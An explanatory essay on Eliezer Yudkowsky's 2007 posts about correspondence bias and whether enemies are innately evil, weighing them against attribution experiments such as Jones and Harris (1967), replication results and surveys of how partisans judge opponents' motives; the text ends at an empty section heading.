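# Yudkowsky's "Correspondence Bias" and "Are Your Enemies Innately Evil?"

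## What the two posts argue

*Correspondence Bias* and *Are Your Enemies Innately Evil?* are short essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning. They appeared on the blog Overcoming Bias on 25 and 26 June 2007, according to the forum LessWrong. The blog's *About* page describes its theme as moving beliefs closer to reality in the face of natural biases. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson wrote most of its posts until early 2009, when Yudkowsky left for a sister blog, Less Wrong, which now also hosts his older posts. Readers call his posts from 2006 to 2009 the Sequences. In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, collected around 340 of them in an ebook, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. The two essays are the fourth and fifth of ten in the part called *Politics and Rationality*, after three essays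 on how political argument goes wrong.

"Correspondence Bias" is about strangers, and "Are Your Enemies Innately Evil?" is about enemies. Together they conflate three questions: how people explain one another's behaviour, whether enemies really are unusual people, and how one should treat enemies. Answering one does not settle the others, since people might be bad at judging character and still have some vicious enemies.

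### The terms

A disposition is a lasting trait of a person, such as a hot temper. A situation is the set of circumstances a person is in. Yudkowsky uses "situation" to include the circumstances a person *believes* he is in, and most of "Are Your Enemies Innately Evil?" depends on this broader meaning.

Yudkowsky, following a 1995 review by the psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Patrick Malone, defines correspondence bias as inferring a lasting disposition from behaviour that the situation can entirely explain. The fundamental attribution error is the claim that people give situations too little weight when they explain what others do. Many people treat the two as the same, including LessWrong's wiki editors in *Correspondence bias*. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022) distinguish them in *Reconsidering the 'bias' in 'the correspondence bias'*. They use "correspondence bias" for the finding that people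 draw inferences from behaviour even when they know that the situation constrained it. The fundamental attribution error is the most famous of dozens of proposed explanations for that finding, and it could be wrong even if the finding is solid.

Yudkowsky defines the fundamental attribution error even more broadly. He says people over-explain others' behavior by disposition "while reversing this tendency for ourselves". Psychologists call that contrast the actor-observer asymmetry, and it is an additional claim that needs its own evidence.

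### "Correspondence Bias"

"Correspondence Bias" begins with somebody kicking a vending machine. An onlooker who sees no reason for the kick concludes that this is an angry person. When the onlooker kicks a machine himself, he thinks anyone would have done the same, because his bus was late, his report is overdue and the machine has taken his lunch money two days running. The judgments differ partly because he knows his own circumstances but not the stranger's, and so attributes the stranger's kick to a bad temper.

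Yudkowsky objects that the onlooker's explanation has a low prior probability, meaning that it is unlikely before one considers the evidence. He points out that late buses are more common than people born so angry that they attack vending machines unprovoked. To support the claim that such people are rare, he draws a loose analogy from genetics. The average human has two to ten expressed mutations, he recalls, but any particular spot in the DNA is very unlikely to have one. Similarly, he reasons, any particular aspect of a person's character is probably not far from average, and whoever proposes an extreme one takes on "a burden of improbability".

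The mutation analogy is weaker than it looks. Temper varies by degrees across a population, so somebody has to be in the angriest one per cent, even without a mutation.

Yudkowsky thinks people reach for the improbable explanation because essences come to mind more easily than mechanisms. People once explained rain by water spirits and fire by phlogiston, a substance that supposedly escaped from burning matter. They explained the effect of a sleeping draught by its "dormitive potency", which only renames the thing to be explained. The actual mechanisms, evaporation, oxidation and brain chemistry, are harder to think of. An inborn tendency to kick vending machines is the same sort of explanation as dormitive potency. Yudkowsky adds that people go on inferring dispositions even after they learn of the situational cause, and cites a 1967 experiment by Edward Jones and Victor Harris on people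 who argued for a position the experimenters had assigned to them.

He then argues that the kicker is also making a mistake. The false consensus effect is the tendency to overestimate how many other people would think or act as one does. In Yudkowsky's example, students who drink overestimate the share of their fellow students who drink, and students who don't drink underestimate it. The kicker's "surely anyone would" is suspect for the same reason. This weakens the essay's main argument more than Yudkowsky acknowledges, because if the kicker overestimates how many people would kick, the onlooker who finds the kick odd is partly right.

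Yudkowsky's next example is himself. He thinks that, given a red button that destroys the world and a green one that stops anybody from pressing the red, almost everyone would press the green. Yet people ask him why he wants to save the world, as though only a traumatic childhood could explain it. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) had begun with a similar observation, that few people would prefer to destroy the world, since even reckless scientists and meddling governments need one in which to pursue their aims. The 2007 essay adds a distinction between his beliefs and his reaction to them. His beliefs about the world's danger are unusual, and it is fair to ask where they came from, but his reaction is ordinary *given* those beliefs. He allows that he may be a victim of false consensus here too, so he bets only that at least "a substantial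 minority" would press the green button if they saw matters as he does.

Both essays centrally advise asking what situation a person sees himself as being in, rather than what strange disposition would match his act, because most people see themselves as behaving normally. Yudkowsky grants that people have dispositions, but claims there aren't enough inherited quirks to have one for each surprising thing people do.

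### "Are Your Enemies Innately Evil?"

"Are Your Enemies Innately Evil?", posted the next day, applies the advice to people we hate. Yudkowsky writes that the bias "redoubles" when someone's actions offend us, and we imagine an evil mutant, a person born with exactly the evil that would explain the act. His example is the nineteen men who hijacked four airliners on 11 September 2001. He argues that they died for what they believed was right. The evil-mutant explanation would be that they saw the United States as a beacon of freedom and attacked it because a mutation had made them hate freedom, which is absurd.

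Yudkowsky's general principle is that "everyone is the hero of their own story." He concludes that anyone who looks for motives that would make the enemy look bad will end up "flat wrong" about what goes on in the enemy's mind.

Yudkowsky cites no study for the principle, and a commenter soon asked whether anyone had carefully collected evidence for it. The rule of method has a separate problem because, as a later commenter pointed out, people misread their own motives. Someone may act from envy or a wish to dominate while sincerely believing that he is acting for justice. The correct motive would then be one that makes him look bad, even though it appears nowhere in his own account.

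Someone can also hate freedom and still see himself as a hero. In the comments, one reader argued that radical Islamists do hate liberal freedom. Another answered with a passage from the Islamist writer Sayyid Qutb, who held that true freedom exists only in a society that obeys God's law and no human master. A person with that view can despise what Americans call freedom and believe he is defending freedom. He and the Americans disagree about what is worth having, and asking what he believes about his situation will reveal only part of that disagreement.

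Yudkowsky's argument against seeing enemies as mutants is an argument against innate evil, and it doesn't rule out evil acquired through upbringing. He writes that the hijackers might have been police officers had they grown up in a different environment. That may well be true, but upbringing shapes dispositions as well as beliefs, so they could still have become men of lasting and unusual cruelty by 2001.

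Yudkowsky turns from individual psychology to group loyalty to explain why the picture of the evil enemy lasts despite being so implausible. He borrows the idea that people treat a political debate as a war and arguments as soldiers from the essay that opens the book's part on politics. If the enemy were evil by nature, that would count in favour of our side, so our side must back the claim however silly it is. People try to outdo each other in denouncing the enemy, and anyone who objects, even on a point of fact, seems to be arguing for the enemy and so becomes a traitor. This explains why a whole group would hold on to the error when some of its members can see through it, which correspondence bias cannot explain. The account is plausible, but the essay gives no evidence for it.

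Yudkowsky suspects another motive, a fear that understanding leads to forgiveness. It is easier to shoot an evil mutant than a person who could have been just like oneself. He answers that one may have to shoot anyway. If an army crosses the border or a man attacks with a knife, the choices are to defend oneself or to lie down and die. Both are tragedies, and he sees no reason to expect a choice that isn't. If somebody must die, it may as well be whoever started the violence, because that discourages more violence and keeps the total number of deaths down. This reasoning doesn't depend on the attacker's character, so it would apply equally to a monster and to a decent man with a false belief.

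In "Are Your Enemies Innately Evil?", Yudkowsky says that although the September 11 hijackers saw themselves as heroes, this does not make their beliefs true, justify what they did, or mean that the passengers of United Flight 93, who fought back, should have let them carry on. He recommends less about how to treat opponents than the essay's reputation might suggest. He asks for an accurate picture of the enemy and a certain sadness, but not for leniency or trust.

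When LessWrong members reread "Are Your Enemies Innately Evil?" in 2011 for the *Seq Rerun*, a group rereading of the Sequences, they used a summary in which the enemy is usually "acting as you might in their circumstances". Yudkowsky meant the circumstances the enemy believes they are in, so the summary makes the enemy sound more reasonable than Yudkowsky did.

Yudkowsky says an accurate estimate of the enemy should usually make one sad, but should occasionally bring real horror. The exceptions are true psychopaths and people with nothing wrong with their brains whose beliefs have "utterly destroyed their sanity". His examples of the second group are Scientologists and "Jesus Campers", named after a documentary about an evangelical summer camp for children. He gives no test for telling this group from other fanatics, so it is unclear why children's preachers should cause horror while men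 who fly airliners into buildings for their faith should cause sadness. At least one commenter thought the hijackers fitted the description very well. Without a test, the second exception could include most of the fanatics the essay is about.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject on 13 September 2007 in "Human Evil and Muddled Thinking", which closes the same part of the book. The essay is largely about George Orwell, who argued that political writers use vague and euphemistic language to defend what they could not defend openly. Yudkowsky readily calls the famines under Stalin and Mao evil, on the ground that they were planned. He argues that evil of this kind depends on confusion, because people who saw clearly what was happening would be revolted and would resist. Those responsible therefore have to keep them from seeing it.

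This fills a gap in the June essay, which doesn't explain where the enemy's false beliefs come from. In the September essay, someone produces them. The followers may still be average people who are heroes in their own eyes, but the person spreading the falsehood could be doing so on purpose, and it is much less obvious that such a person acts on honest beliefs about his situation. A commenter objected that Stalin and Hitler knew exactly what they were doing and that clearer thinking would only have made them more effective. The reply in the thread, that Orwell wrote for the people who made excuses for Stalin, is fair about Orwell but doesn't explain Stalin himself.

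### Testing the probability argument

Comparing how common late buses and furious mutants are is only half of the calculation. The other half is how often each kind of person kicks the machine on each kind of day. An example with invented figures shows what difference this makes.

Suppose we watch a million people for one day each. One person in 100 is hot-tempered, and one day in 20 is awful. Hot-tempered people kick the machine on 5% of ordinary days and 30% of awful ones. Everyone else kicks it on 0.01% of ordinary days and 2% of awful ones.

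| Person and day | How many | Chance of a kick | Kicks | Share of all kicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot-tempered, ordinary day | 9,500 | 5% | 475 | 28% |
| Hot-tempered, awful day | 500 | 30% | 150 | 9% |
| Average, ordinary day | 940,500 | 0.01% | 94 | 6% |
| Average, awful day | 49,500 | 2% | 990 | 58% |

Yudkowsky is right that the kicker is most likely an average person having an awful day. Such people account for 58% of the kicks, and an onlooker who concludes that the kicker is an angry person will be wrong more often than not. But hot-tempered people account for 625 of the 1,709 kicks, so the onlooker would be right to make a very large change after one kick, raising the chance that this stranger has a hot temper from 1% to 37%.

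If the onlooker then learns that the day really was awful, the chance of a hot temper falls to 13%. It stays above the original 1% because most people don't kick the machine even on awful days. The definition of correspondence bias refers to behaviour that the situation can *entirely* explain, and a late bus does not entirely explain a kick.

If average people kicked on 0.5% of awful days instead of 2%, with hot tempers as rare and awful days as common as before, the chance that the kicker has a hot temper would be 65%, and the onlooker's snap judgement would probably be right. Inferring a trait from an act therefore requires knowing both how rare the trait is and how often ordinary people do the same thing under the same pressure. False consensus distorts estimates of the second figure, because people who would kick think that nearly everyone would.

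Forsyth (2004), in *Inferences about Actions Performed in Constraining Contexts*, suggests that three processes may combine to sustain correspondence bias, including people's intuitive estimates of how common a trait is in the population. Some of what looks like neglect of the situation may therefore come from these estimates.

The first comment under "Correspondence Bias" made much of this argument. The commenter wrote that the less we know about a person's character, the more we should infer from what the person does, so it is reasonable to read more into a stranger's behaviour than into our own. Someone who, after decades of living with himself, is 99.9% sure that he has an ordinary temper should put the chance that he has a hot one at only about 5% after a single kick, compared with 37% for the stranger. The same kick can therefore support different conclusions without bias. The commenter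 thought the real fault was overconfidence, with people inferring far more than one small sample allows. This seems to explain the vending machine example better than the essay does, since a rise from 1% to 37% is sound but does not justify concluding that the stranger is an angry person.

Another commenter imagined a hundred people, one of whom is kicking a machine. The kick is evidence that this person is among the angriest and also that he is in one of the most infuriating situations, and the question is which is true more often. In the invented example, the kick makes both more likely, and the chance that the kicker is having an awful day rises from 5% to 67%, so evidence for a situational explanation need not count against a dispositional one.

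The second objection concerns the hijackers. A commenter on the second essay observed that people who do such things are rare, and that although many admired the attacks, few imitated them. In the terms of the example, the rate at which ordinary people act this way under the same pressure must be tiny. So something probably set these nineteen apart from the very many others who shared their religion, region and grievances.

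Whatever set the hijackers apart need not have been evil or inborn. It might have been a recruiter, a circle of friends, a belief that other people lacked, or an acquired trait. The low rate of such acts among ordinary people supports a given disposition as the explanation only if people who have it act at a much higher rate, which can be learned only by studying them. The same thread also contains a good reply to the idea that the hijackers were literally mutants, which is that no single generation of mutation could produce anything as specific as a readiness to die for a cause, least of all in nineteen men who then found one another.

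Yudkowsky has an answer to this objection. By "situation" he means the situation as the person sees it, so people who lived in the same places as the hijackers but believed different things were not in the same situation. This defends the claim but leaves open why these men came to hold such rare beliefs, a question Yudkowsky agreed was fair to ask about his own unusual views. And if many others held the same beliefs but stayed at home, the beliefs don't explain why so few people acted as the hijackers did.

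Yudkowsky's argument is stronger when there are many wrongdoers. He writes that if it took a mutant to do monstrous things, history would look very different, because mutants would be rare. When a war or a purge needs hundreds of thousands of people, there cannot be enough born monsters to carry it out, so most of those who take part must be fairly ordinary. This reasoning does not rule out that the nineteen September 11 hijackers were born monsters, because a population of many millions could include that many.

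## Experiments on how people explain behaviour

In *Correspondence Bias*, Yudkowsky misdescribes the experiment he offers as evidence. He says that listeners think a speaker leans toward the side he argued on abortion, even when they know that chance decided which side he took. The paper he cites, Jones and Harris's *The Attribution of Attitudes* (1967), reports two experiments about Fidel Castro's Cuba and one about racial segregation, but none about abortion.

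### The essays on Castro and the speeches on segregation

In the first experiment, 51 students at Duke University each read a 200-word essay on Castro's Cuba, supposedly an exam answer by a student at another university. The writer had supposedly been told to criticise Castro's Cuba, to defend it, or to do whichever he liked. The readers then estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour). Their own attitudes averaged 32.

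When the writer chose his side, readers assumed he believed what he wrote, and rated the defender at 59.6 and the critic at 17.4. They still rated the defender higher when the exam question assigned the side, at 44.1 compared with 22.9 for the critic.

Jones and Harris had originally set out to test whether free choice matters more to observers when an opinion is unpopular. They wondered whether some readers had missed the instructions or doubted the story. So in the second experiment, with 97 students, they presented the essay as the opening of a college debate, where people often argue for things they don't believe. Those who read an assigned defence of Castro clearly understood the set-up, because they rated the debater's freedom at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom, but they still inferred an attitude that matched the essay.

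The third experiment used recorded speeches by a supposed Northerner or Southerner. The listeners heard the experimenter give the speaker a list of ready-made arguments, so a fluent speech was weaker evidence that he had thought of the arguments himself. The scale here ran from 15 to 105, with higher scores indicating stronger opposition to segregation.

| Topic and speaker | Free choice: for / against | Gap | Assigned side: for / against | Gap |
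|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castro, exam answer | 59.6 / 17.4 | 42.2 | 44.1 / 22.9 | 21.2 |
| Castro, debate | 57.7 / 22.9 | 34.8 | 41.3 / 23.7 | 17.6 |
| Segregation, Northerner | 37.7 / 90.1 | 52.4 | 59.7 / 89.5 | 29.8 |
| Segregation, Southerner | 28.9 / 80.8 | 51.9 | 47.9 / 73.2 | 25.3 |

In every case, assigning the side cut the gap roughly in half. Observers therefore allowed substantially for the situation, but the gap should have disappeared if the assignment fully explained the speech. Yudkowsky's summary, that people "don't seem to properly discount" the behaviour, is fair.

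His mistake about abortion probably comes from *The Correspondence Bias* (Gilbert and Malone, 1995), the review that supplies his definition. The review illustrates the finding with politicians randomly assigned to read pro-choice or pro-life speeches, and cites the 1967 paper. The change of topic is harmless, but the random assignment matters more. In the debate experiment an adviser chose the side, and a reader could reasonably suspect that advisers give debaters the side that suits them, a possibility that random assignment would have ruled out.

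The debate experiment also had some students write an essay for an assigned side before they judged the debater, to test whether having been in the same position helps. It made no consistent difference to their ratings. Among students who had not written an essay, those who read the assigned defence tended to attribute attitudes close to their own to the debater, which resembles the false consensus effect. The correlation was 0.93, but it came from only seven people.

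### Four causes

Suppose a terrorist threatens a hostage, who then denounces his own country. An observer needs to know about the threat and how people usually behave under such threats. He then has to judge accurately how hostile the speech was, and should conclude that the hostage sympathises with his captors only if it was more hostile than the threat would lead him to expect. Gilbert and Malone argue that something can go wrong at each step, and that psychologists have failed to agree on the cause of correspondence bias because it has four causes.

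The simplest cause of the bias is lack of awareness. In a 1977 experiment by Ross, Amabile and Steinmetz, students were arbitrarily assigned to be quizmasters or contestants. The quizmasters wrote questions from their own obscure knowledge, the contestants missed most of them, and observers concluded that the quizmasters were brighter. Gilbert and Malone suggest that the observers could not see how much the game favoured the quizmasters. An observer can also see a situation clearly but fail to see it as the actor does. If a homeowner shoots Santa Claus after mistaking him for an armed intruder, a juror has to imagine not knowing who it was. Yudkowsky warns against failing to take the actor's view when he tells readers to ask what situation people see themselves as being in.

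Observers can also misjudge how strongly a situation affects behaviour. Students asked to write an essay against their own opinions very rarely refuse. Yet when Sherman asked students in 1980 whether they would agree to do this, nearly three quarters predicted that they would not. An observer who expects most people to refuse will conclude that those who comply believe what they wrote.

The same mistake can also lead observers to overlook a person's disposition. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an experimenter ordered people to give someone what they believed were severe electric shocks. Observers underestimate how many people obeyed, so they judge those who obeyed too harshly and give too little credit to the few who refused, whose behaviour really was unusual.

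Inflated categorization happens when knowledge of the situation changes how the behaviour looks. In 1976, Snyder and Frankel showed people a silent film of a woman being interviewed, and told some that the topic was sex and others that it was politics. Among people who learned the topic after the film, those told it was sex made allowances for it and thought her less anxious by nature than those told it was politics. Among people who learned the topic beforehand, those told it was sex thought her more anxious by nature. They expected her to be nervous, so they saw more nervousness in her behaviour, and they didn't allow enough for the topic to offset this.

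The last cause is incomplete correction. Observers seem to infer a trait quickly and with little effort, then adjust for the situation, which takes attention. In 1988, Gilbert, Pelham and Krull showed people a film of a nervous woman, with subtitles giving the topics of her conversation. Most viewers made allowances for her nervousness when the topics were her sexual fantasies rather than her hobbies. Viewers who had to memorise strings of words while watching made no such allowances, even when the words were the topics themselves.

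The four causes need different remedies, which matters for Yudkowsky's advice. His vending machine example illustrates lack of awareness, since the onlooker doesn't know about the late bus. The readers of the Castro essays already knew about the assignment, so telling them about it could not have helped. Knowing about the situation can even make the error worse, as when someone who has heard that a man was provoked sees more anger in his face than is there.

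Starting from the situation is not always safer. Krull found in 1993 that observers who were trying to understand the situation inferred from the woman's nervousness that the topic was stressful. When they were busy with another task, they failed to allow for the possibility that she was a nervous person. A reader who follows Yudkowsky's advice in a hurry could make the same mistake, which is the opposite of correspondence bias.

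### Replication and differences between people

The effect has held up in a large replication project. In Many Labs 2, 186 researchers from 36 nations and territories repeated 28 psychological findings. They tested each one in more than 60 laboratories, with a median sample of over 7,000 people, according to the Center for Open Science's *28 classic and contemporary psychology findings replicated*. Only half of the findings replicated, and Medical Xpress (2018) names correspondence bias among those that did. This shows that people reliably make the inference, but not whether they are wrong to make it.

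How far the effect varies between cultures is less clear. The Many Labs 2 researchers concluded that where a study took place made little difference to their results. Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and Muthukrishna dispute this, partly because most participants, wherever they lived, came from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic backgrounds or resembled people who did. Studies designed to compare cultures have found differences. *Individual Differences in Correspondence Bias* (Scopelliti, Min and colleagues, 2018) cites one in which the bias was much weaker among Koreans than among Americans when the experimenters made the constraint on the writer more obvious. People everywhere may make much the same quick first inference but differ by culture in how far they then correct it. Yudkowsky's claims about what "we" do may therefore fit Americans better than people in general.

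Scopelliti and colleagues also wanted to know whether some people are consistently more prone to the bias than others. They tried 36 questions on 150 Americans and kept ten of them. In one, a struggling freelance writer's first paid job is to write in favour of a Senator Smith for a political magazine, and respondents say how confident they are that the writer supports the senator. Other questions concern ability, nervousness and morality. People who were confident in one answer tended to be confident in the rest. The scale's internal consistency was 0.83, above the 0.70 that researchers usually require. So there seems to be a general tendency towards the bias, and it is distinct from intelligence.

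People with high scores on this scale were more likely to blame somebody for an accidental injury and to believe a coerced confession. They made less allowance for a job's difficulty when judging how well an employee had done it. They were also worse at separating a fund's performance from the overall market's when choosing investments with real money at stake.

Scopelliti and colleagues reduced the bias, mainly among the people most prone to it, by making information about the situation easier to process. This is encouraging for anyone who designs personnel files or briefs juries. The experimenters changed the information rather than the observers' habits, so the result isn't evidence that training works.

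### Explaining one's own acts

None of the experiments so far asked people to explain their own behaviour, so they cannot support the actor-observer asymmetry, the other half of the fundamental attribution error as Yudkowsky describes it. Most of the vending machine story depends on this asymmetry.

A meta-analysis that the psychologist Malle published in 2006 combined 173 studies from 113 articles and found almost no asymmetry on average. The average effect lay between −0.015 and 0.095 standard deviations, depending on the statistical model, and psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small. Psychologists had long treated the asymmetry as settled. Malle and the philosopher Knobe quote textbooks and reviews that call it "pervasive" and "firmly established", and report that the evidence does not support these descriptions.

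Malle found that the asymmetry does appear for bad events, where people blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's on character. For good events it reverses, and people credit their own successes to character and other people's to circumstances. The two patterns roughly cancel out in the average across all the studies.

This seems at first to support the post, since kicking a vending machine is a bad act, as are the acts of enemies. Malle also found the asymmetry in studies of hypothetical events, and the vending machine example is hypothetical. Yudkowsky's description of how people explain behaviour is broadly right for the cases he cares about.

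Yudkowsky's explanation, that people know their own circumstances but not a stranger's, is less well supported. It should apply equally to good acts. Someone who gives money to a beggar may know that he has just been paid, but not whether a stranger who also gave had been, so he should attribute his own gift to payday and the stranger's to generosity. Malle found the opposite pattern for good events, which suggests that people favour explanations that make them look good. If so, learning more about the other person's day will only partly help, because people would also have to distrust the excuses they make for themselves.

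Malle's result doesn't show whose explanation is right. When a man blames a stranger's kick on temper and his own kick on a late bus, he may be unfair to the stranger, too easy on himself, or both.

### Whether the inference is a mistake

Gilbert and Malone call the inference an error because it breaks the logical rule that an act gives no grounds for inferring a disposition if the situation is enough to explain it. In *Reconsidering the 'bias' in 'the correspondence bias'*, Walker, Smith and Vul reply that this rule treats situations and dispositions as though they determined what a person will do, when they only make an act more or less likely. They argue that, by a probabilistic standard, the classic results are consistent with unbiased reasoning.

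The 1967 data from Jones and Harris give a good argument that readers should infer something about a debater's attitude from an assigned speech, though how much is disputed. Students rated support for Castro at 33 for a debater who was told to defend him but gave a balanced speech, against 41 for one who defended him as told. It is reasonable to suspect that a debater who equivocates when told to defend Castro doesn't much like him. If an equivocal speech is evidence against support for Castro, a wholehearted one must be evidence for it, because the reader's possible conclusions, weighted by their probability, must average out to what the reader believed before.

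How much a reader should infer from the essay depends on how readily opponents of Castro would comply. Suppose that 20% of students support Castro and that all of them would write a wholehearted defence when told to. If 90% of the other students would too, reading such an essay should raise the chance that its writer is a supporter from 20% to only 22%. If just a quarter of them would, it should rise to 50%. About a quarter of Sherman's students expected to comply with a request of this kind. A reader with the same expectation could reason perfectly and still end up far too sure that the writer meant it. The error would then come from a false belief about how strong the situation is, which is the second of the four causes above.

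This defence doesn't fit all the evidence. The readers in the debate experiment said the debater had very little choice, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that most people in his place would have refused. They may have thought the quality of the arguments revealed his real opinion, as Jones and Harris suspected. But in the segregation experiment the speakers had a list of arguments to draw on, and the gap was as large a share of the free-choice gap as before. Showing that the ratings are consistent with sound reasoning also proves little unless somebody separately measures what the readers believed about compliance.

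A LessWrong post of June 2015, *In Defense of the Fundamental Attribution Error*, makes a more practical case. It accepts that people make mistakes in the laboratory, but argues that researchers can easily design a study in which a habit fails, and that the important question is whether the habit leads to more mistakes in ordinary life. The post also gives a version of the first commenter's argument about strangers. If an unknown author writes a stupid article, they are probably a bad writer, but a proven author who does so is probably having an off day. The post's writer thinks the real error is in how people explain their own behaviour. While giving up smoking, the writer noticed that they kept making excuses about terrible days, and they think Yudkowsky's kicker is doing the same thing when he blames the bus.

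Gilbert and Malone had conceded twenty years earlier that laboratory experiments cannot show how often people underestimate the power of situations in general. Social psychologists choose situations whose power people will underestimate, because those are the interesting ones. Sometimes people overestimate a situation's power. In a 1958 experiment by Strickland, supervisors attributed a worker's honest performance too much to their own watchfulness and too little to the worker's honesty.

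Readers of the 2015 post were not persuaded that this justifies the habit. One objected that correspondence bias means giving dispositions more weight than they deserve, so correcting for it must make a person more accurate. That is true by definition, but it doesn't show how much weight dispositions deserve. Another noted that the post offers no evidence that people get the balance right on average. The post's writer agreed that there was no evidence either way, but still thought that people are roughly well calibrated for the culture they grew up in.

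The results on confessions and investments count against that view, at least for some people. Outside the laboratory, police coerce confessions and investors have to tell a good fund from one lifted by a rising market. The people most inclined to infer dispositions do worse at judging such cases.

The closest thing to everyday evidence in the thread came from a part-time teacher, who could recall three badly mistaken first impressions among just over 50 students. The teacher admitted that confirmation bias might have made this record look better than it was. Another problem is that the teacher formed these impressions at a community center and checked them mostly against what the students went on to do there. A different commenter had thought some shop staff were grumpy people, until he or she went in earlier in the day and found them much more cheerful. The judgement had worked well enough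 while the commenter only shopped late in the day. Similarly, people who meet an enemy only during a fight never see how he behaves the rest of the time.

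## Surveys of how people see opponents, and studies of people who do violence

Few people in these experiments had any reason to dislike the person they were judging. *Are Your Enemies Innately Evil?* is about how people judge their enemies, and it makes two factual claims: that we think our enemies are evil by nature, and that most of them are ordinary people who think they are in the right. A reader asked in the comments for studies showing that people see their enemies as evil rather than misguided. Psychologists and pollsters have since published several, but they almost never asked whether people thought the evil was inborn.

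### Love and hate as motives

The best support for the first claim comes from *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict* (2014). Waytz, Young and Ginges asked 285 American Democrats and Republicans why one of the parties engages in conflict with the other. Half rated their own party's motives and half rated the other party's, on a scale from 1 to 7. "Love" meant empathy, compassion and kindness towards one's own side, and "hate" meant dislike, indifference and hatred towards the other. The average ratings were 4.47 for love and 3.63 for hate when people rated their own party, and 3.53 for love and 4.56 for hate when they rated the other. Only 19% of the sample leaned Republican, but the two parties' answers followed the same pattern.

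The researchers then interviewed 497 Israelis by telephone and 1,266 Palestinians in person, and asked why many Israelis supported bombing Gaza and why many Palestinians supported firing rockets into Israel. Answers ranged from 1 ("certainly no") to 4 ("certainly yes").

| Action | Israelis' ratings: love / hate | Palestinians' ratings: love / hate |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli support for bombing | 3.10 / 2.30 | 2.77 / 3.45 |
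| Palestinian support for rockets | 2.23 / 3.27 | 3.34 / 3.29 |

Each side thought the other acted more from hate than from love. Waytz and colleagues call this a bias, by which they mean a tendency in the answers, not necessarily an error. If we take each side's account of itself as the standard, Israelis were almost exactly right about Palestinian hate, which they rated at 3.27 and Palestinians rated at 3.29, but they underestimated Palestinian love. Palestinians mainly overestimated Israeli hate.

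The Palestinian answers also fit poorly with Yudkowsky's rule that the enemy's own story will not make the enemy look bad, since Palestinians attributed nearly as much hate as love to their own side. The researchers suggest that anger and hatred may be more acceptable to express in a group that has less power and feels oppressed. If so, admitting hatred doesn't look bad to the people who admit it, and the rule still holds in a weaker form.

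Hatred can also be a real motive. In *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, Weisel and Böhm (2015) had sports fans and supporters of political parties play games for money against rival groups. Earlier research had suggested that people join such conflicts mainly to help their own side. Weisel and Böhm found that hatred of the other side could matter too, depending on how bitter the rivalry was and whether it had a moral basis.

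Hughes and Stewart (2025), in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, replicated the American result in samples of 635 and 641 partisans, and again when 500 of the second group answered three months later. People who felt more threatened by the other party saw its motives more negatively, but they didn't see their own party's motives more positively. It isn't clear whether feeling threatened leads people to see the other party's motives more negatively or the reverse, because believing that people hate you is a reason to feel threatened.

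Seeing hate in opponents is still not the same as thinking them innately evil. The closest anyone has come to testing the word "innately" is another survey by Waytz and colleagues, in which 498 Israelis were asked whether they agreed, for example, that Palestinians can't really change their basic characteristics. Israelis who saw more hate than love in Palestinians agreed with such statements more often, but the correlation was only 0.27, so one belief accounts for about 7% of the variation in the other. People can also think someone's character is fixed without thinking that person was born with it.

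People may not hold these views very firmly either. In the last of the five studies, 331 American partisans rated both parties, and the researchers offered some of them money for judging the other party accurately. Those who got no offer rated the other party higher on hate (5.27) than on love (3.89), while those who got one rated it higher on love (4.70) than on hate (4.35). The money may have made them think harder, or they may have guessed what the other party would say about itself and given that answer.

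### Stupid or evil

Asking people only about love and hate doesn't reveal whether they think their opponents are stupid. Hartman, Hester and Gray (2022), in *People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil*, had Americans rate both political sides on six descriptions of unintelligence, such as "illogical", and six of immorality, such as "have bad intentions". In all four of their studies, with 1,660 people in total, both sides rated their opponents as more unintelligent than immoral. In the representative sample of 633 people, opponents scored an average of 4.35 for unintelligence and 3.98 for immorality on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant neither agreeing nor disagreeing.

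The gap in that sample was much smaller than in the online samples, where it ranged from 0.69 to 0.99. Wording may explain part of the gap, since it is easier to say that someone is "not thinking clearly" than that he is "willing to harm others". Hartman and colleagues reject this explanation because people showed the same pattern when they rated their own group. But easier wording in the unintelligence items would produce that pattern too. A better reply is that the gap was wider for opponents than for people's own group in all four studies, which wording alone doesn't easily explain.

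The earlier research on which they based their prediction is more damaging to Yudkowsky's claim. People tend to believe that others have a "true self" that is good, including members of groups they dislike and distrust. Liberals and conservatives both attribute the other side's ideology more to environment than to the other side's own agency, which is nearly the opposite of imagining an evil mutant. An early commenter on the post raised a similar objection, that people picture suicide bombers as gullible and brainwashed.

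When people call someone evil, they are often making a claim about what that person knew. In *You're Not Just Wrong -- You're Evil*, published two months before Yudkowsky's post, Rule (April 2007) quoted a Washington Post column on the Iraq war. Opponents of the war believed that President Bush had deliberately misled the country, while supporters conceded mistakes but no deceit. The two camps disagreed about whether Bush knew the claims were false, and neither view depended on a belief about his innate character.

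People overestimate how many of their opponents lack ordinary moral standards. Puryear, Kubin and colleagues, in *People believe political opponents accept blatant moral wrongs, fueling partisan divides* (2024), asked about acts that nearly everybody condemns, such as homicide, child pornography and cheating on a spouse. Participants in a sample of about 700 Americans guessed that 23% of their opponents approved of them. The real figure was under 5% for both parties, according to Scientific American.

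The same people guessed that 13% of their *own* party approved, which is also far too high. So at least 8 of the roughly 18 points by which they overestimated their opponents' approval reflect a low opinion of people in general, or the difficulty of guessing small percentages. They also thought that more than three quarters of their opponents condemned these acts. A 50-cent bonus for accurate guesses made no significant difference, so this misjudgment seems harder to correct than the one about love and hate, although the bonus was small.

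Information can change this view of opponents. Puryear and colleagues told some participants that one opponent thought these acts immoral, which should have been obvious. These participants dehumanised the opponent less and were more willing to engage with him, and in one experiment they also dehumanised the whole opposing party less.

### What the polls measure

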